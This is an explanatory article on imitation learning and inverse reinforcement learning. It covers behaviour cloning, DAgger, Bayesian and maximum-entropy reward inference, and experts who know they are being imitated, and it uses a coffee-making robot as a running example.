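# Learning from experts who know they are being imitated

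## What does learning from demonstrations assume about the expert?

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by observing an expert perform it. Researchers also call it imitation learning or apprenticeship learning, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) uses all three names for the same framework. The expert may be a person or a machine. The method is useful in practice because people can often show a task that they could not program, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) explains. Robots have learned to tie knots and fly model helicopters this way, and developers train language models partly on example answers written by people.

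Suppose a woman makes coffee every morning for a week while a household robot records what she does. After that, the robot makes the coffee alone. The woman is the expert and the robot is the learner. The week of recording is the learning phase, and whatever the robot does afterwards is the deployment phase.

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the mug stands and how much water is in the kettle. An action is something the expert or the learner can do in a state, such as filling the kettle. A policy gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state, so the woman's kitchen habits are a policy even if she could not write them down. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, from the empty kettle to the full cup. A reward function scores each state or action by how good it is for the expert, for example plus ten for a hot cup by seven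 o'clock and minus one for every minute of work.

A Markov decision process combines the states, the actions, the reward function, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on what happened in the kitchen earlier. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward function and the machine searches by trial and error for a policy that earns a lot of reward. The coffee robot has trajectories but no reward function. It may start with a prior, the probability it assigns to each candidate reward function before seeing any demonstrations, and then use the demonstrations to update the prior to a posterior, the probabilities after seeing them.

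### Copying and reward inference

Copying, or behaviour cloning, treats the woman's action in each recorded state as the correct one. The learner trains a model to predict her actions, then does what the model predicts. Reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function that would explain her actions, then plans a policy that scores well on it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as the difference between how an expert solves a task and why. If she moves the kettle to another shelf, a copying robot may keep reaching for the old shelf, while a robot that has inferred the reward can plan a new route to the same cup. A copying learner that makes a mistake can end up in states that no demonstration covers, and reward inference can go wrong because many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

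A robot that infers a person's reward should not adopt it as its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that learns from a person's mornings that she wants coffee. The robot's objective has to be that she gets coffee, not that it gets coffee for itself.

In practice the two methods overlap. In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, on the website Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes "liberal" from "conservative" learners. A liberal learner tries to work out the expert's actual goals and pursues them, possibly by means she never used. A conservative learner tries to do at least as well as she did under each of a large class of possible preferences, which forces it to stay close to her behaviour. So a learner can use reward functions throughout and still end up copying the expert.

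### The demonstration-by-expert assumption

Reward inference and copying both need some link between what the expert does and what it would be good to do. The usual link is the demonstration-by-expert assumption, that the expert maximises reward as if no learner were present. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it for a game in which a human and a robot first take turns and the robot then acts alone. The human satisfies the assumption if on each of her turns she takes the action with the highest immediate reward, regardless of how it affects the robot's beliefs. Reward inference uses the assumption in its calculation, because her actions are evidence about the reward only given some theory of how she chooses them. Copying involves no theory of her motives, but anyone who builds a copying robot still assumes something similar, that the recorded actions are the ones the robot should take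 when it is alone.

People make slips, so many algorithms use a noisy version of the assumption. The Boltzmann expert, named after the physicist's formula for the energies of particles, picks action *a* in state *s* with probability

P(*a* | *s*) = exp(Q(*s*, *a*) / τ) / Σ exp(Q(*s*, *b*) / τ)

Here Q(*s*, *a*) is the value of the action, meaning the total reward she can expect after taking it, and the sum runs over every action *b* open to her. The temperature τ sets how noisy her choices are, from almost always taking the best action near zero to choosing almost at random at very high temperatures. Suppose grinding fresh beans has a value of 2 for her and instant coffee a value of 1. She then grinds beans on 98% of mornings at a temperature of 0.25, 73% at a temperature of 1 and about 52% at a temperature of 10.

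The temperature that the learner assumes also determines how much it infers from a single morning. Suppose the robot starts with two candidate reward functions, each with a prior of one half. Fresh beans are worth 2 and instant coffee 1 under the first, and the numbers are reversed under the second. The robot sees her grind beans once. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of that action under the candidate, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. After this one observation, the posterior probability that she prefers fresh beans is 98%, 73% or 52%, depending on whether the robot assumes a temperature of 0.25, 1 or 10.

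Christiano, however, objects in Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that humans are not rational agents with some random noise added. People hold false beliefs and put off what they resolved to do. Such errors tend to run in one direction, so a longer recording does not average them out. He also argues that the model of the expert's mistakes is the main part of reward inference, since it determines which parts of her behaviour the learner should discard. A model that predicted her perfectly, mistakes included, would only let the learner mimic her. He grants that a simple error model can be good enough in a narrow domain such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

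How much experts ignore the learner depends on who they are. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that when no human expert is available, the expert is typically an algorithm, often one too slow for real-time use, which a neural network learns to reproduce with less computation. The algorithm computes the same answer whether or not anyone records it, so it is harmless to assume that the expert ignores the learner. With human experts, it varies. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, argues that imitation is a dominant way of training machine learning systems, even where nobody calls it that: object recognition systems copy the people who label images, and translation systems copy translators. A translator whose old texts end up in a training set was writing for readers, while someone whom a company pays to label images knows that a machine will learn from the labels.

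### An expert who foresees the learner

Once the woman knows that the robot will take over next week, she has reason to care about how her demonstration affects every cup of coffee it makes later, as well as the cup she makes today. Write V(*d*) for the value to her of carrying out demonstration *d*, and L(*d*) for the value to her of what the learner does after seeing it. Under the demonstration-by-expert assumption, she maximises V(*d*) alone. A strategically aware expert, one who foresees how the learner will use the demonstration, maximises something more like V(*d*) + L(*d*), which may change the best *d*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that making coffee efficiently in front of a passive robot is an inefficient way to teach it. She might do better to show it where she keeps the spare coffee and what to do about a pot that has stood on the hot plate too long.

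A robot that still assumes an indifferent expert will misread this lesson. She opens the cupboard to show it where the spare coffee is, although the tin on the counter is full. A robot that copies her learns to open the cupboard every morning. A robot that infers rewards must conclude that she likes the cupboard open if it assumes a low temperature, and can dismiss the action as a mistake if it assumes a high one. None of these robots learns to look in the cupboard when the tin runs out.

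Formally, the change is in what the expert's policy depends on. In the definition that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use, the policy maps states of the environment to probabilities of actions, and the learner does not appear in it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that their game always has an optimal pair of policies that depend only on the current state and the robot's belief about the reward, except that the human's policy also depends on her private knowledge of the reward. An expert who follows such a policy may act differently in two identical kitchens because the robot's beliefs differ, so recordings of her do not describe a fixed habit.

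It helps to distinguish four kinds of expert by how they respond to the presence of a learner. A literal expert ignores the learner and does the task, making the coffee as she would on any other day. The demonstration-by-expert assumption describes her correctly, apart from some noise.

A pedagogic expert chooses her demonstration for what the learner will conclude from it, even if that makes the coffee slower or worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that in some games this is the human's best response even to a robot that expects a literal expert. Calling her a "teacher" could be confusing, because in machine learning the word is already used for distillation, where one network, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis avoid the term for this reason and illustrate the difference with a car at a crossroads. An imitation learner receives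 the expert's choice, "turn right", while a student in distillation learns to match the teacher's full distribution, such as 80% right and 20% left.

Sometimes the learner lacks the ability to do the task the expert's way, and knowing more about the expert's wishes would not help. For example, the robot's gripper may be unable to turn the hand grinder. An expert who adapts to the learner's limits makes the coffee from ready-ground beans while the robot watches, giving it a routine it can follow. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposed a general version of this, where the human operator still has to accomplish the task but looks for a way to do it that the machine can imitate.

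An expert who conceals wants the learner to know less, or to be able to do less, than an honest demonstration would allow. The woman may leave out the sugar while the robot is recording because she does not want its manufacturer to know about it. A café owner may hide the step that makes her coffee better than her competitors'. She is worse off if the learner performs well, so L(*d*) falls as its performance improves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game excludes this kind of expert because the human and robot receive the same reward. They contrast their game with principal–agent models in economics, where an employer has to design incentives for an employee who has his own desires.

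### Actions that gather information

An information-gathering action is one that an agent takes to learn something. The robot may open a cupboard to see whether any coffee is left, or ask the woman whether she wants decaffeinated. Opening the cupboard reveals a fact about the world that doesn't depend on who will drink the coffee, whereas her answer reveals part of the reward function.

A planner with a fixed reward function can work out that looking in the cupboard is worth a few seconds if the tin may be empty. But a planner that simply maximises its current best guess about the reward places no value on an answer that would change that guess. In an essay on Arbital, Christiano describes one remedy, which is to give the learner a fixed objective of maximising the user's expected utility given everything the learner will have observed by the end, including future conversations. What the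 user wants then becomes an ordinary empirical question, and the planner values an answer to it just as it values looking in the cupboard.

Experts sometimes gather information before acting, and sometimes they already have what they need. A woman who bought the milk yesterday pours it without smelling it first. A robot that copies her will also pour without checking, although it has no information about the milk's age. If she foresees this, she can smell the milk anyway, just to teach the robot to check.

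### How the idea developed

Copying is the older of the two methods. In 1988 the ALVINN project at Carnegie Mellon University trained a small neural network to steer a vehicle from camera images. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed the problem of reward inference, which is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising from measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. In 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Russell, presented three algorithms for this problem. The paper takes "observed, optimal behavior" as the input, so the problem statement itself assumes that the expert behaves optimally. It names apprenticeship learning as one possible use.

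Pieter Abbeel and Ng developed that use in 2004. Christiano describes their method in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. It alternates between finding a reward function that separates the expert from every policy the learner has produced so far and training a new policy to score well on it. Christiano concludes that this amounts to imitation. The learner never does better than the expert, and it picks up every quirk of hers that a linear function of the chosen features can measure.

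In posts from 2015 and 2016, Christiano asked whether imitation could keep much more capable AI systems under control. Arbital's *Against mimicry* examines a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Christiano found the idea more sensible than it looks but seriously flawed, mainly because most realistic machines cannot match human performance exactly in any rich domain. He tried to fix this by proposing that the human meet the machine halfway. He suspected that researchers had already been making such adjustments without saying so, by choosing tasks and methods that the available systems could handle.

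In June 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Abbeel and Russell, also described an expert who knows she is being imitated. Their expert changes her behaviour because the machine does not know what she wants, whereas Christiano's does so because the machine cannot do what she does. They modelled the interaction as an assistance game, in which human and robot share a reward function that only the human knows. They warned designers to expect experienced users to give demonstrations that speed up learning, which would violate the assumption the algorithms make.

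Researchers have not reorganised the field around this warning. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis sort recent methods by the data the expert supplies (states and actions, or states only) and by whether the learner infers a reward. They mention in passing that an expert might be unwilling to reveal her actions, but they do not classify methods by whether she knows about the learner or how she responds if she does.

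## What does a learner gain and risk by copying behaviour?

Copying can pass on skills that are hard to specify. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Copying also spares the learner most of the trial and error of reinforcement learning, which often takes thousands or millions of steps, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note. The main risk is that mistakes can build up in states that no demonstration covers.

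### Behaviour cloning step by step

The developer first records the expert and splits the recording into pairs of a state and the action she took in it. The developer then chooses a policy class, the set of policies the learner can represent, such as all possible settings of one neural network. Training searches this class for the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. Finally, the learner runs that policy on its own. It picks an action, reaches a new state and picks again.

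Training usually measures the fit with the logarithmic loss, which adds up

log(1 / π(*a* | *s*))

over all recorded pairs, where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy π gives to the expert's action *a* in state *s*. A policy that gives her action a probability of 90% incurs a loss of 0.11 for that pair, and one that gives it 1% incurs a loss of 4.6. Minimising the total is the same as maximising the likelihood of everything she did in the recording.

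Supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model on example answers to prompts, is a case of behaviour cloning. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the next state is the same text with that token added. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, point out that the same description fits next-token prediction in general. That includes pretraining on internet text, where the experts are millions of people who were mostly writing for readers other than the model.

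### Why small errors compound

The learner trains only on states produced by the expert's behaviour, but in deployment the states it meets depend on its own earlier actions, so one mistake can change all the states that follow.

Suppose a task has 100 steps and a robot errs with probability 1% at each step, as long as it is in states like those in the recording. If it recovers from every error at once, it gets 1 step wrong on average. Now suppose that it never recovers, so that every step after the first error is wrong as well. Step *t* then goes right only if the robot has made no error up to and including that step, which has probability 0.99^*t*. The expected number of wrong steps is

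Σ (1 − 0.99^*t*) ≈ 37, summed over *t* = 1, ..., 100.

Suppose a robot that copies an expert has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step. If it never recovers from a mistake, it takes about 37 wrong steps on average in a 100-step task and about 114 in a 200-step task. If it recovers at once, it averages 1 wrong step in the shorter task and 2 in the longer one.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this into a general bound. If a task has *H* steps (its horizon), the learner's error rate on the expert's states is ε, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, then the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most ε*H*². This is because the chance that the learner ever leaves the expert's path is at most ε*H*, and leaving it adds at most *H* to the total cost. For the robot above, the bound is 100 steps, which overstates the damage, but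 in some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of the horizon.

Getting back on the path by luck does not help much. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts a sequence. The example's formula for the expected number of mistakes is the one that results if a second error cancels the first. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, this learner still gets about 29 steps wrong on average.

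### DAgger: labels for the learner's own situations

The standard remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in the same paper. The learner first trains on ordinary recordings of the expert. It then acts and records the states it reaches, including those its mistakes lead to. The expert labels each state with the action she would take there, and the learner retrains on the old and new data together. After several rounds, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation. Optionally, the expert controls some steps in the early rounds, so that a bad first policy does not fill the dataset with states that a better one would never visit.

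If the robot knocks over the coffee tin, an ordinary recording may not show how to deal with beans on the floor, because the woman never spills them. With DAgger, she sees the robot's spill and labels it "pick up the tin".

The guarantee depends on how much harm one wrong action does. Let *u* be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A policy with error rate ε on the states it visits then has a total cost at most *u*ε*H* higher than the expert's. If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to the horizon, but if a mistake is irreparable, *u* can be as large as *H* and the bound is again quadratic. DAgger finds a policy that comes close to this guarantee after a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uH*, provided that some policy in the class fits the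 expert's labels well. In tests by Ross and colleagues, it outperformed earlier methods on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning algorithm as the expert.

DAgger requires the expert to stay available, which can be expensive or impossible. She knows about the learner, since she spends her time correcting it. But the analysis treats her as a literal expert, one who gives the action she would take herself, even if she thinks another action would be easier for the learner.

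### When the horizon penalty disappears

For years, researchers usually took these results to mean that plain copying suits short tasks and that long ones need an interactive expert. But as early as 2020, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* showed that DAgger and other methods that query the expert cannot improve on behaviour cloning in the worst case. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra found conditions under which the horizon penalty for plain copying disappears.

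Their learner uses the logarithmic loss, and its policy class contains the expert's policy. If the expert is deterministic, meaning that she always takes the same action in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's expected total reward falls short of hers by at most

8*R* · log(2|Π| / δ) / *n*.

Here *R* is the largest total reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and *n* is the number of recorded runs. The horizon does not appear, so with a million candidate policies and δ = 5%, about 14,000 recorded runs are enough to keep the shortfall below 1% of *R*, whether each run has a hundred steps or ten thousand.

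The proof measures error over whole runs, not single steps. If only 1% of runs contain any departure from the expert, the learner loses at most 1% of *R*, however long the runs are. The example of the robot that gets 37 steps wrong is consistent with this because it holds the error rate at 1% per step, which over 100 steps means a 63% chance of at least one error. Foster and colleagues instead hold the number of recordings fixed. A longer recording contains more information about the expert, so the error rate per step can fall as the task gets longer.

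The horizon can come back in several ways:

- *R* may itself grow with the horizon. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then *R* = *H* and the loss grows linearly, which is still better than quadratically.
- The learner may need a separate policy for each step. The bound stays flat only if the steps share parameters, as they do when one network handles all of them. Without sharing, log |Π| grows with *H*, and DAgger can have a real advantage.
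- The expert may randomise. With rewards at every step, the number of recordings needed can then grow with the square of the horizon, and querying the expert does not remove this in general.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, varying the length of the task. As the task got longer, the copying learner's loss relative to the total reward stayed flat or fell slightly. Results for language generation were broadly similar but less clear. Most practical systems share parameters across steps, so these results considerably weaken the old argument for interactive experts. They do not settle the matter, because they rest on the assumption that the learner can represent the expert's policy.

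### Where copying still fails

A small model that copies a larger one often cannot represent the larger model's policy. Rohatgi and colleagues studied next-token prediction in that case, measuring error as the squared Hellinger distance between the model's and the expert's distributions over complete texts. Even if the small model could achieve an error of ε², next-token prediction can return a model with an error of the order of ε²*H*, where *H* is the length of the text. No loss that is a sum over single tokens removes this factor of *H*. A different estimator avoids it in principle but is impractical to compute. For one simple family of models, Rohatgi and colleagues prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can do much better.

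Apart from task length, what the learner can represent also affects whether interaction helps. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that can represent how valuable each action is under the expert's policy, but perhaps not the policy itself. An expert may have arbitrary habits in choosing between equally good actions, and a learner that only has to match her reward can ignore them. Their algorithm, OVI, queries the expert in the states the learner reaches, and learns a policy as good as hers under this weaker condition. They also prove that recordings alone are not enough in general. In simulated control tasks, OVI's lead over both behaviour cloning and DAgger was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

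Robots face another problem, because many of their actions are continuous quantities such as angles and forces. A learner can reproduce the choice "turn left" exactly, but its steering angle will always be slightly off, so an argument based on the chance of never departing from the expert no longer applies. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can grow exponentially with the horizon. If the learner's policy is smooth and deterministic, this can happen even in stable systems, where the effects of a disturbance die out on their own.

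The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert, and the learner cannot tell from the recordings which one it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, but it would not imitate the expert. Any smooth policy that imitates her closely will destabilise one of the two. In a simulation of such a system, acting randomly and doing nothing both gave larger errors at first, but in the long run they did better than every policy learned from the expert.

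This is a worst case, and the walking robot of Foster and colleagues showed no such growth even though it also had continuous actions. The worst case still helps explain why robotics engineers use action chunking and diffusion models, both of which reduced the error in the simulation. With action chunking, the policy commits to several actions before taking a new observation. Diffusion models generate actions by removing noise step by step and can represent complicated distributions over them.

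Changing the recordings can work too. Simchowitz and colleagues show that simple behaviour cloning avoids the blow-up if the expert's actions keep the system stable and her runs are spread widely enough over the possible states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both chunking and deliberate exploration during recording as remedies. An expert who always performs the task perfectly along the same path may therefore be a poor source of data, and one who knows about the learner could leave that path on purpose. *Physical AI* similarly concludes that a low error on the recordings does not guarantee success in execution, and that when a copying robot fails, engineers should check which states the data cover before they blame supervised learning.

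### Matching the expert's feature counts

A learner can also imitate the results of the expert's behaviour instead of her individual actions. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) starts from a list of features, measurable properties of a state such as "the car is in the right lane" or "the car has just hit another car". The paper assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights *w*. The feature counts μ(π) of a policy π are the average total of each feature over a run, with later steps discounted. The policy's value is therefore *w* · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature counts have the same value whatever the weights are.

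The algorithm needs an estimate μ_E of the expert's feature counts, and it needs to be able to work out good policies for a given reward, for instance in a simulator. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if this margin is below a small tolerance ε.
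4. Otherwise treat the weights as a reward function, train a new policy to maximise it, add the policy to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 is a classification problem, with the expert in one class and the learner's policies in the other. A support vector machine, a standard classification method, can solve it by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. In step 4 the learner trains to make its behaviour harder for the classifier to distinguish from the expert's.

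As an example of an intermediate reward, suppose the features are "hot cup by seven" and "clean counter", each scored once per morning. The woman manages them on 90% and 60% of mornings, so her feature counts are (0.9, 0.6). The robot's first policy scores (0.2, 0.7). The weights that best separate the two point in the direction (0.7, −0.1), which rewards hot coffee and slightly penalises a clean counter. The penalty appears only because the robot has so far left the counter clean more often than the woman has, not because anyone wants it dirty.

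Training on this reward might give a second policy that always produces coffee but makes a mess, at (1.0, 0.1). The mixture of the two policies closest to the woman is at about (0.70, 0.33), and the next weights, roughly (0.20, 0.27), reward both features. Suppose training on these weights gives a third policy at (0.9, 0.8). The robot can now match the woman exactly by choosing a policy at random each morning, with probabilities of 4%, 28% and 68% for the first, second and third.

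If the final feature counts lie within ε of the expert's, the values differ by at most ε for every reward that is linear in the features with weights of length at most 1:

|*w* · μ(π) − *w* · μ_E| ≤ ‖*w*‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their learner matches the expert's feature totals on average, so it does about as well as she does under that reward, though it does not necessarily recover the reward itself. The number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares with 64 features, it approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied her actions.

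This procedure therefore uses rewards as a tool for imitation. Each reward describes a difference between the learner and the expert, and the algorithm discards the reward once that difference is gone. In the coffee example, the third policy makes as much coffee as the woman and leaves a cleaner counter, but the mixture adds mess to match hers. Christiano's remark on Arbital that the method never outperforms the expert applies to this mixture. Abbeel and Ng also let the designer inspect the list of policies and pick one, and a designer who likes clean counters would pick the third.

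In their driving experiment, one of them drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The learner reproduced all five. In the nasty style, it scored 0.133 on the collision feature, against 0.117 for the human, and the reward behind the chosen policy had a large positive weight on collisions. The method cannot detect that the demonstrator was only acting.

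### Assumptions about the expert and assumptions about the reward

Guarantees for behaviour cloning assume that the expert's policy belongs to a limited class. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that this is often the wrong assumption to make. A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in approach, wording and punctuation. A learner needs to produce only one of them and doesn't need to know how often a particular student would write each. They propose assuming instead that the reward function, which determines which answers are correct, belongs to a limited class, and assuming nothing about how the expert chooses among correct answers. This assumption is strictly weaker when the expert always answers correctly.

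Maximum likelihood, the principle behind supervised fine-tuning, can fail under this weaker assumption. Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and there are two candidate reward functions. Only 0 is correct under the first, which is the true one, while both answers are correct under the second. A correct expert always answers 0, which never rules out the second reward function. If the policy class contains every way of answering correctly under either function, a policy that answers 0 on the questions it has seen and 1 on all others maximises the likelihood. It can be wrong on almost every new question, however many examples it has seen. Restricting the class to policies that choose evenly among the correct answers fixes this case, but Joshi and colleagues construct others where maximum likelihood still fails.

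Their own learner starts by giving every candidate reward function a weight of 1. For each new question, it adds up the weights of the reward functions under which an answer is correct, and gives the answer with the highest total. In the example, 0 is correct under both candidates and 1 under only one, so the learner answers 0. It then sees the expert's answer, but isn't told whether its own was correct, and updates the weights. If the expert's answer is wrong under a reward function, that function's weight drops to zero. If the expert's answer is right under it and the learner's is wrong, the weight doubles. Otherwise the weight stays the same.

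These updates never increase the total weight, which starts at the number of candidates. Each real mistake doubles the weight of the true reward function, so the learner can make at most log₂(number of candidates) mistakes. With a million candidates, the limit is 19. A simple majority vote among the candidates that fit the data could make a number of mistakes proportional to the number of candidates. The guarantee weakens gradually if the expert sometimes answers badly.

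The practical difficulty is computation, since the learner has to search all possible answers for the one with the highest total. Viano and colleagues describe existing reward-based methods as intractable for long chains of reasoning for a similar reason. To get around this, they propose OVI, which works token by token but has to query the expert.

The change of assumption matters a great deal when the expert knows about the learner, because the standard analysis of behaviour cloning needs recordings of one fixed policy. An expert who chooses her examples according to what the learner has already understood does not follow a fixed policy. The guarantee of Joshi and colleagues still holds if she picks her answers adaptively, as long as the questions arrive independently and each answer is correct, so she may always show the clearest of several correct solutions. The guarantee weakens if she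 gives up some reward to teach, as the woman did with the cupboard.

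## What does inferring the reward add, and how much can behaviour reveal?

A learner that has inferred a reward can plan with it when circumstances change. Economists infer preferences from behaviour for the same reason. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. Past data could not show what a much lower tax would do, because the tax had hardly varied. So economists estimated what Danish drivers want from a car and calculated how they would respond to tax rates Denmark had never tried.

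### Bayesian reward inference

Suppose the woman buys her coffee at one of two cafés, A and B, and the robot will later fetch it for her. The robot considers two candidate reward functions. Under "prefers A", coffee from A is worth 2 and coffee from B is worth 1. Under "prefers B", the values are reversed. The robot gives each candidate a prior of one half and assumes a Boltzmann expert with a temperature of 1. Such an expert picks the better option with probability 73%, as with the fresh beans and the instant coffee, so one visit to A raises "prefers A" from 50% to 73%. Each further visit to A multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, so three visits bring them to about 20 to 1, or 95%. A visit to B would divide the odds by the same factor.

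Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), developed this method for tasks with many steps. The posterior probability of a reward function *R* after a recording *D* is

P(*R* | *D*) ∝ P(*R*) · Π P(*a* | *s*, *R*),

where the product runs over all recorded pairs of state and action. Each factor is the Boltzmann probability of the action, with Q-values calculated for an expert who pursues *R* optimally from then on. The learner thus has to solve a planning problem for every candidate it considers. Since there are infinitely many candidates, the algorithm takes a random walk through them that spends more time at the probable ones. The designer can put knowledge of the task into the prior, for example that most states have a reward close to zero.

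The formula multiplies the probabilities because Ramachandran and Amir, like the standard analysis of behaviour cloning, assume that the expert follows one fixed policy.

They also prove that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the optimal one for the average of the reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. After three visits to A, the average reward is 1.95 for A and 1.05 for B. If A closes, the reward-learning robot goes to B, because coming home with nothing is worth 0. A copying robot has learned only to go to A, since its recordings contain no alternative. But the reward learner's choice of B comes partly from the prior, because both candidate reward functions make coffee from B worth at least 1. Three visits to A are no evidence that she would rather have B's coffee than none.

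### Maximum-entropy reward inference

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. If every action has a predictable result, the probability of a path ζ is

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ).

Here f_ζ lists the total of each feature along the path (such as miles of motorway or number of left turns), θ contains the reward weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. This distribution has the highest entropy of all those that match the expert's average feature totals, so it favours no path over another beyond what the matching requires. To find θ, the learner repeatedly adjusts each weight in proportion to the expert's average total for that feature minus the model's. If taxi drivers use motorways more than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up.

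What the learner infers depends on whether the model assigns probabilities to whole paths or to individual actions. Suppose one road leads straight from the woman's house to the café, while another splits into two further on, and all three routes are equally good. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. Ramachandran and Amir's model applies the Boltzmann formula at each junction, so it gives the direct road a probability of one half and the other two routes one quarter each. If she uses all three equally often, their learner will wrongly infer that she likes the direct road less than the other routes.

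Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The maximum-entropy model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the actual distance on 53% of the test trips. The figure was 50% for the junction-by-junction model and 43% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. Most of the gain over the fastest-route model therefore came from learning what drivers care about besides time. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps has since used reward inference on 110 million trips, which improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%.

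They also describe a different interpretation of the noise. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, a visit to the worse café is a mistake. Economists who use an almost identical formula assume that the person always chooses correctly, for reasons the observer can only partly see. Perhaps the woman went to B because she was meeting a friend there. A robot that treats the visit as a mistake will never go to B while A is open, even when she would have had a good reason to.

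### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Even if the Boltzmann model is right, the frequencies of her choices reveal only differences in value:

log(P(*a* | *s*) / P(*b* | *s*)) = (Q(*s*, *a*) − Q(*s*, *b*)) / τ.

If the woman goes to A on 73% of mornings and the temperature is 1, A is worth 1 more than B. The two cafés could be worth 2 and 1, or 0 and −1. In the second case she would rather have no coffee than B's, and the robot should stay at home when A closes.

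Economists often solve this by fixing the reward of one action in advance. Suppose they set the reward for staying at home to 0, and the recordings show her at A on 66.5% of mornings, at B on 24.5% and at home on 9%. The natural logarithm of 66.5/9 is 2 and that of 24.5/9 is 1, so the rewards for the cafés must be 2 and 1. If the 0 is wrong, the model will still fit her behaviour perfectly, but its rewards will be wrong.

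Tasks with several steps have a further ambiguity. Take any function *h* that assigns a number to each state, and define

*r_h*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *h*(*s′*) P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) − *h*(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor and the sum runs over possible next states *s′*. The new reward leads to exactly the same behaviour as the old one. It moves reward to an earlier or later step.

For example, suppose the woman can take tram 1 to café A or tram 2 to café B, and there is no discounting. One reward function gives 2 for coffee at A and 1 for coffee at B. An equivalent one gives 2 for boarding tram 1 and 1 for boarding tram 2. It gives nothing for coffee, but there is a penalty for leaving a café without coffee. Both explain everything she does. But if the trams swap routes, a robot with the coffee reward switches to tram 2, while a robot with the tram reward stays on tram 1 and ends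 up at B.

This also happened in an experiment Rawat and Rust describe, in which a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs after training. A learner whose implicit reward depended on how the body moved before the damage failed completely. Another, using a method designed to separate the reward from such effects, developed a new crawling gait.

Watching the expert in a second environment reveals her reward up to a constant, if actions change the state differently enough in the two environments. In the example, the robot would only have to see which tram she takes after the change. But this assumes that the robot knows how her choices depend on her reward.

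### Can behaviour separate goals from mistakes?

Christiano isolates this difficulty in what he calls the easy goal inference problem. A learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls the problem easy because data and computation are not limited, but he considers it wide open. The table already predicts the person's behaviour perfectly, so predictive accuracy cannot show which parts of that behaviour are mistakes. He expects ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour without solving this problem. He writes that cognitive science might solve it, but might also show that the question has no well-defined answer.

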